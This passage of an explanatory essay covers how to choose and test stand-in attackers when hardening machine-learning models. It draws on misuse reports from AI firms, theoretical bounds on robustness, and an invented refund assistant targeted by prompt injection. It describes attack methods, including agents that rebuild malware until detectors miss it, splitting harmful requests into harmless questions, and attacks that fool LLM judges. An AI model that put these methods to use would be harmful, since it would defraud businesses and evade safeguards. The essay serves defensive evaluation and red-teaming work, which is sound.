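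Academic work seldom considers such obstacles or the money and effort needed to overcome them. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave the cost of an attack in money, and none counted human effort. Researchers usually judge an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it uses, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. A real attacker who was short of time might well prefer the third-place team's approach.

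*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws eight lessons from Microsoft's tests of more than 100 of its own systems. The testers imitate real-world attacks on the complete system, going beyond safety benchmarks for the model alone, and use one scheme of threat models to describe security and safety risks across all the products. The paper acknowledges open questions about how to do such testing and accepts that some scepticism about its value is healthy. Because the testers are stand-ins for real attackers, their experience is better evidence of what could go wrong in a product than of what criminals choose to do.

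### What AI companies report about misuse

Language model developers can observe some real attackers directly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes users, apparently in China, who seem to have used models from OpenAI and another American company for a surveillance operation and for propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases, including covert influence campaigns, fake job offers and comment spam. By October, OpenAI was increasingly finding attackers who combined several AI models. One influence operation, probably from Russia, had returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

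Attackers who divide their work this way show each company only part of it. A request to write a video prompt or correct a letter may be harmless on its own, so even a model that refuses every harmful request would help with it. OpenAI's October report also says that attackers were fitting AI into their existing methods rather than building new ones around it, for example to make a scam more efficient and free of errors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) finds that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts. Most jailbreak research assumes an attacker who wants one forbidden answer from one model, which describes these people poorly.

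The attackers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) relied on AI much more heavily. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. In most of its hacking cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the operation, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One criminal group stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Another attacker claimed that two of the companies it was extorting had paid it rewards for reporting security flaws. Honest security research and preparation for a crime can evidently look alike, which makes them hard for a model to tell apart.

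Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that high-risk attackers now stand out by how they orchestrate AI rather than by their technical skill. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in its summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), that 67.3% of the accounts had used AI to write malware.

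That percentage covers only accounts that Anthropic noticed and banned, and its tools may detect malware more easily than other kinds of misuse. Anyone who hid their purpose well enough is missing from the sample, like the phishing pages that a detector classified as legitimate with high confidence. The case studies are even more selective, since Anthropic describes them as the most notable and novel activity it has found and says they "aren't typical misuse". They can show that a kind of attack happens, but not how common it is.

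Even a lack of observed cases is hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and noted that they have strong safeguards. Those safeguards may have stopped attackers. Attackers may also have preferred other Claude models that already did what they wanted, or misused Fable without anyone noticing.

### Why past attacks do not define the action space

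Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker takes the cheapest route to the goal, and gives up if even that costs too much. If so, records of past attacks mostly contain the methods that were cheapest at the time. Suppose a working phishing page earns $200 and there are three ways to get it past a detector. Removing the logo costs $5, altering the page by hand until it passes costs $80, and an automated search for a nearly invisible change costs $400.

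| Situation | Cheapest route left | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| No defence against any of the three | Removing the logo, $5 | Removes the logo |
| The detector copes with missing logos | Altering by hand, $80 | Alters the page by hand |
| The detector also copes with alterations by hand | Automated search, $400 | Gives up |
| The same detector, but a search now costs $50 | Automated search, $50 | Runs the search |

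A researcher who collected pages in the first situation would find only missing logos. Training on those pages would block that attack, so attackers would switch to another and the next collection would look different. This substitution means that the real attack set A depends on the defence and on prices. The phishing studies may have found no optimised attacks only because a blurry logo still worked.

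Cheap defences can still be useful despite substitution. In the third situation the attacker gives up, even though the detector has no protection against the search. Apruzzese and colleagues make a similar case for defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, who are more common in practice. But the detector deters the attacker only while the search stays expensive. In the example, once a search costs $50, an attacker would prefer it to altering pages by hand, even where the manual method still works.

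### Agents that keep trying

Researchers still claim that attackers do not compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. But the citation adds no new evidence, and the original data came from 2022, before capable AI agents existed.

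An attacker can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and repeats. This takes more attempts than following a gradient, so it used to require patience or programming skill, both of which an AI agent can now supply.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, that used AI agents to check whether security products were detecting its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware, and they were designed to continue until no product detected it. Such groups had long rebuilt their tools after each detection, but each round took skilled work. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted this burden back onto defenders, and that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get around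 new detections faster than defenders can deploy them.

This is direct evidence of automated, repeated search by a real attacker, but it comes from one group with a government's aims and probably its budget. The report gives no success rate or number of attempts, and it mainly discusses static detections, which recognise known malware, rather than classifiers hardened by adversarial training. The report also says that the wider practice of running attacks through AI agents has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. Free software that anyone can download has helped it spread. CyberScoop, in its coverage of the report, mentions an operation run by Chinese undergraduates that produced software exploits.

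The prompt injection tests showed that a small-time criminal could already afford an automated search against a language model. This weakens the argument that ordinary phishers will never run such searches, which rested largely on cost, though they may still have no need to. The absence of these searches from phishing pages collected in 2022 is therefore not enough reason for a developer to leave them out of a threat model in 2026.

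## How to justify and test the choice of a stand-in attacker

A developer who knows something about the likely attackers still has to choose an attack to train on and defend that choice. The developer might argue that the proxy includes every attack that matters, that resisting it is the minimum requirement for a safe system, that robustness to it has carried over to other attacks before, or that it is the only attack the developer has enough compute to train on.

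### What each reason supports

A guarantee requires P to contain every attack in A. The botnet experiment came close to this, and a certified patch defence achieves it as long as the attacker uses a single patch of the assumed size. The developer has to show that A contains nothing outside P and that the model withstands a competent search for attacks in P.

A proxy can be justified as a minimum requirement only when it is used as a test, and only if the real attacker could carry out every attack it includes. If it includes attacks the real attacker couldn't carry out, even the test can mislead, as PGD did for the face recognition networks adversarially trained on rectangles.

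If a proxy has transferred before, that is a reason to try it, but the result may not hold for a different model. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested detectors of faked video and images against attackers whose models or data differed from the defender's. Where the mismatch was large, adversarial training sometimes reduced robustness. Training on more varied attacks helped, including against an attack left out of training.

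The slowness of realistic attacks can justify training on a proxy, but it is a poor reason to test only on one, because testing needs far fewer attacks. Even AIMED, the slow realistic attack on malware detectors, could produce 100 test files in about 76 minutes.

### A bound on the gap

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) asked when robustness to a training attack must carry over to a stronger attack. They call the training attacker (P) the source threat model and the real attacker (A) the target threat model. They define a threat model only by its action space, which is the set of inputs the attacker could submit in place of each input x, including x itself. An attacker is foreseen if A lies inside P, and unforeseen if A contains all of P and more. Their bound applies to unforeseen attackers.

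They divide a model into a feature extractor h, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a classifier g, which turns those numbers into an answer. The variation of h over A is

V(h, A) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in A(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

To compute it, take each example, find the two inputs available to the attacker whose features are furthest apart, and average those distances. If L_A and L_P are the average worst losses over A and P, then

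L_A − L_P ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, A)

Here σ limits how fast the output of g can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the output changes. The argument is short:

1. For one example, take the worst input in A and the worst input in P. Since A contains P, both are in A, so their features differ by at most the largest distance in the definition.
2. The classifier g can stretch that difference by a factor of at most σ, and the loss can stretch the result by at most ρ.
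3. Averaging over examples gives the bound.

Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1, ρ and σ are both 1, and the variation is 0.1. A model with a loss of 0.2 under the training attack then has a loss of at most 0.3 under the real one. If the variation is 3, the bound is 3.2, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1.

A developer who doesn't know A cannot compute V(h, A). Dai and colleagues therefore introduce an expansion function s, which converts variation over P into an upper bound on variation over A. The function s must satisfy s(V(h, P)) ≥ V(h, A) for every feature extractor h that training could produce, and it must approach zero as its input does. The gap is then at most ρ · σ · s(V(h, P)), so reducing variation over P also reduces the bound on the gap.

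Such a function doesn't always exist. If P allows no changes, variation over P is zero for every model, however badly the model does under attack. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists for linear feature extractors and norm bounds under a mild condition, but they have no such proof for neural networks. They measured several hundred saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks, and a straight line with a fairly gentle slope was enough in every case. This is encouraging for L-infinity and L2 attacks, the only kinds they measured, but it isn't evidence about patterned glasses.

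### Where the bound is too loose

The two linear classifiers in the first section show how loose the bound can be. Classifier 1 puts all its weight on one of ten features, and classifier 2 spreads its weight evenly. If we treat the score as the only feature, the variations are as follows.

| Attacker | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Can change every feature by up to 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
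| Can also choose to change a single feature by up to 4 | 8 | 0.8 |

The expansion function has to hold for both classifiers, so it must map 0.6 to at least 8. For classifier 2, 8 is ten times the true variation. A developer who knows only the variation over P gets the same limit for the robust classifier and the fragile one.

Variation also counts feature movements that make the right answer more likely. If a chatbot's users can type anything, A contains every possible text, so the variation covers almost everything the model can output. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be quite loose and may predict the loss from unforeseen attacks poorly.

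The theory has been more useful for designing a training method. Dai and colleagues added a penalty on variation over P to ordinary adversarial training. With L-infinity training on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy against an attacker who could choose among the training attack and four others from 2.48% to 12.59%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82.83% to 72.91%. It also raised one version of perceptual training's accuracy against the full perceptual attack from 2.2% to 29.7%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 1.5 points.

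A later bound, in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, does not require A to contain P, so it covers sets that only partly overlap, such as typos and synonyms. It adds together how far each attack can move the model's outputs from their original values, plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. It requires a loss that has a maximum and doesn't jump suddenly, so it doesn't directly apply to the usual training loss, which has no maximum, or to the error rate, which jumps whenever an answer changes. Computing the bound also requires running the real attack, and a developer who can do that can measure the loss directly.

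### Rules for describing the attacker

Theory rarely settles the choice, so the developer has to test it. Carlini and colleagues recommend that a defence meant for security model a realistic adversary and justify any norm bound. They also object to limits on an attacker's methods that the attacker's situation doesn't explain. For example, hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

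A defender may keep some information secret if the secret is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, but a fixed set of random numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can work out the numbers by subtraction.

Carlini and colleagues also advise against testing only with the attack used in training, and recommend counting attack success example by example, as union accuracy does. They warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences do not pass them all.

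### Measuring success on a language model

Checking whether a classifier chose the wrong label is easy. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that "harmful" has no comparable definition, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Such judges often count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, and an attack may fool the judge as well as the model it targets. If a developer built the same judge into the product and blocked every answer it flagged, the product would get a perfect score while still letting through every harmful answer the judge missed.

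It can also be unclear what should count as an attack. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage they have just supplied learns nothing new. A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe, so evaluating a defence also requires measuring how much usefulness the model loses. This is difficult because no single accuracy score covers everything people use a chatbot for.

Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must still recognise real guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can express the same knowledge in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. This reply is strong when the attacker wants information, but it applies less to agents. Rando and colleagues note that prompt injections often have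 a clear goal, such as sending an email, which testers can check directly. Developers should define a successful attack as an observable action wherever they can.

### Choosing an attacker for a refund assistant

Suppose an online shop wants a language model to answer its support emails. The model reads each customer's messages and attachments, looks up the order, and can refund up to $100 without a person's approval. The shop plans to train the model against a cheap proxy attacker, a program that pastes false instructions into the text of ordinary emails. The shop and its figures are invented.

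The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends first stating clearly what the safeguards must achieve, preferably including the attackers considered and any assumptions. Here the assistant must not pay refunds that the shop's rules forbid, and the attacker is a customer who wants such a refund. For evidence about these customers, the shop has 60 emails from the past year in which staff found a false claim or a forged receipt, and a web forum where people exchange advice on getting refunds.

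This evidence shows that such customers exist and will write several emails. It reveals little about how they would treat an AI system, because last year they were writing to people. The shop therefore adds an attacker who runs an automated search, which is cheap enough to be worth running for a $100 refund.

The next step is to list what this attacker controls and compare it with the proxy.

| Part of the system | What the attacker can do | What the proxy does |
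|---|---|---|
| Text of an email | Write anything, at any length | Pastes in false instructions |
| Attachments | Send any image or document | Nothing |
| Conversation | Read each reply and write again | Sends one email |
| Accounts | Open new ones at a small cost | Nothing |
| Order records and refund rules | Nothing | Nothing |

Nobody reads the emails before the assistant pays, so the attacks don't have to look natural, and barring the stand-in attacker from using strange wording would be unjustified. The list shows several gaps before training begins. It also suggests a defence that needs no training, an ordinary program that compares the order date with the refund deadline and blocks late refunds regardless of the email's content.

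### Holding out whole families of attacks

The shop collects four families of realistic attack: false claims in a single email, forged attachments, persuasion over several emails, and automated search. It keeps the forged attachments and the multi-email persuasion out of training and uses them for testing. Holding out a random tenth of all the attacks instead would make the test too easy, because the model would have trained on very similar ones.

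Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect on classifiers that detect malicious prompts. One classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It was 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training. The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. In a separate test, a classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time.

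If the shop adds a filter that blocks suspicious emails, it should also fix the filter's threshold before the test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that fixes one threshold in advance at a low false-alarm rate, removes duplicates across datasets, and checks whether the threshold still works on a dataset left out of training.

### Comparing three models

The shop now compares three versions of the assistant. One had no adversarial training, one was trained on the proxy, and one was trained on the two realistic families that the shop did not hold out. Each faces the same 500 held-out attacks, and an attack counts as successful if the payment records show a forbidden refund.

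| Test | Undefended | Proxy training | Realistic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks resisted | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Genuine requests handled correctly | 95% | 93% | 92% |

The proxy closes (70 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40) = 60% of the gap, by the measure used earlier for malware and text. The 95% margin of error is about ±9 points with 500 independent attacks and would be about ±21 with 100. The true uncertainty is larger because attacks from the same family tend to succeed or fail together. The second row of the table shows whether the model resists attacks by refusing every refund.

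The remaining 20 points could come from a mismatch or from weak training. As in the experiments on glasses and stickers, the shop checks by testing the proxy-trained model on the attack it was trained against. The model resists 97% of new attacks from the program, and 94% when a stronger search is used to find the most effective wording of the pasted instructions. It has learned to resist P, so its 70% on realistic attacks points to a mismatch. If the stronger search had reduced its score to 68%, the shop should have improved the training before blaming the choice of proxy.

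The shop also has to check that the stronger search works. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps, which should make little difference if the search has already found the worst attacks. They also recommend running a new attack on a system known to be weak. A search that can't defeat even the undefended assistant is probably faulty.

### Letting testers adapt

The held-out attacks existed before the model did, so the shop also needs testers who can study the finished assistant. The US standards agency NIST reports that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more robust than its predecessor to previously tested attacks, but that new attacks developed for it succeeded much more often. Testers should also repeat their attempts, because a language model can respond differently each time. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports the agency's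 finding that repetition raised the average attack success rate from 57% to 80%.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call it naive to conclude that outsiders will fail just because a company's own testers did, since outsiders may put in much more effort. To compensate, they suggest giving the testers full knowledge of the defences or loosening the filters' thresholds. They also recommend keeping the testers separate from the people who built the defence, because the builders may share its blind spots.

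Suppose the shop's testers spend 200 hours and find eight methods that work, or one every 25 hours. If an attacker can use each method to get ten refunds of $100 before the shop notices, they make $40 an hour. If the shop notices after three refunds, they make $12 an hour, and far fewer people would bother. This calculation assumes that every attacker has to find a method alone, but someone who reads about one on a forum spends almost no time.

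Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use testers' time in a similar way for large-scale harms. Their model assumes that an attacker needs r answers, obtains Q per week from an unguarded system, and spends an extra time E(r) getting past the safeguards. Then

chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) weeks = chance without safeguards after r/Q weeks

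If an attacker needs three weeks of help and takes five weeks to get past the safeguards, they reach the same chance of success after eight weeks instead of three. Experts then estimate how many attackers would give up before that. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain, but a developer who uses them has to say how much delay is enough.

### Checking after release

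After release, many more people will look for weaknesses, and some will share what they find. Clymer and colleagues propose that testing continue while the system is in use, and that the developer fix safeguards or restrict access within a month of a forecast that the risk will become too high. In their example simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be far too slow for the shop, where people could use a shared method to get refunds the same afternoon. The shop needs an automatic limit on total daily refunds.

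*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* gives a more precise way to state such a promise. It sets one limit on the loss for attacks discovered within a grace period and a stricter limit afterwards. The shop might promise that a new attack will succeed at most 30% of the time in its first week and 10% after that. It can test the second promise after each update, but it can only estimate the first, using attack families that it left out of training. The shop also needs to retest old attacks after every update, because training on new attacks can weaken the model's resistance to old ones. If the shop rents its model, it should repeat the tests regularly, since Rando and colleagues warn that providers may change models without announcing it.

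### Objections

A held-out set is itself a proxy, and it becomes a worse one each time the developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose 20 versions of the assistant each have a true robustness of 70%, and the shop tests them on 100 attacks. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 79% by luck. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) makes a related point about models meant to resist harmful retraining, which may be overfitted to a stand-in attacker in ways the tested settings don't reveal. The shop can use one set for development and keep another for a single final test, then replace both with newer attacks. For the same reason, the developer Clymer and colleagues describe trains on testers' attacks only through the routine process that fixes known weaknesses after release.

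At $50 an hour, the shop's 200 hours of human testing cost $10,000, as much as 100 fraudulent refunds. A small shop might reasonably lower the refund limit to $20 and rely on cheaper automated tests. For a system that could help someone make a weapon, $10,000 is very little, and bug bounties have cost far more. In either case, the developer can run automated attacks first and use human testers only on versions that withstand them.

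Nobody can test against an attacker who doesn't exist yet. Held-out attack families give some idea of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks, but the developer chose those families too. This limitation matters most where one successful attack can do severe damage before anyone can react. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

A broader P can also make the system worse for ordinary users, so Goodfellow's advice to estimate how often attackers will turn up applies here too. For the L-infinity classifier of Dai and colleagues, the variation penalty lowers accuracy by 9.92 points on unaltered pictures and raises it by 10.11 points under attack. If all errors are equally bad, the penalty is worthwhile only when at least about half of all inputs are attacks. If an error under attack is 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, 1% is enough.

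### What the developer may claim

The claim should match the tests that the developer ran. It should also name the model version and the date.

| Outcome | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The model withstands the training attack, with no other test | It resists that attack. Its robustness to real attackers is unknown. |
| A proof covers all of P, and P contains everything the attacker controls | No attack in A can succeed on the inputs that the proof covers. |
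| The model fails a stronger search of P | Training was too weak to show whether the proxy is suitable. |
| The model withstands P but fails held-out realistic attacks | The proxy leaves a gap, and the gap-closed figure gives its size for those attacks. |
| The model withstands held-out attacks, but no tester adapted to it | It resists known kinds of attack by people who do not adapt. |
| Adaptive testers succeed | An attack takes about as much time as the testers needed, or less if someone shares a method. |
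| Adaptive testers fail | Attackers with similar skill and access would probably need more than a stated amount of time. |

The last claim should include a number. Suppose the shop's testers had no successes in 200 hours. If successes arrive at a constant average rate, the shop could say with 95% confidence that such testers would need more than about 67 hours per success on average, but it could not say that the assistant is secure.
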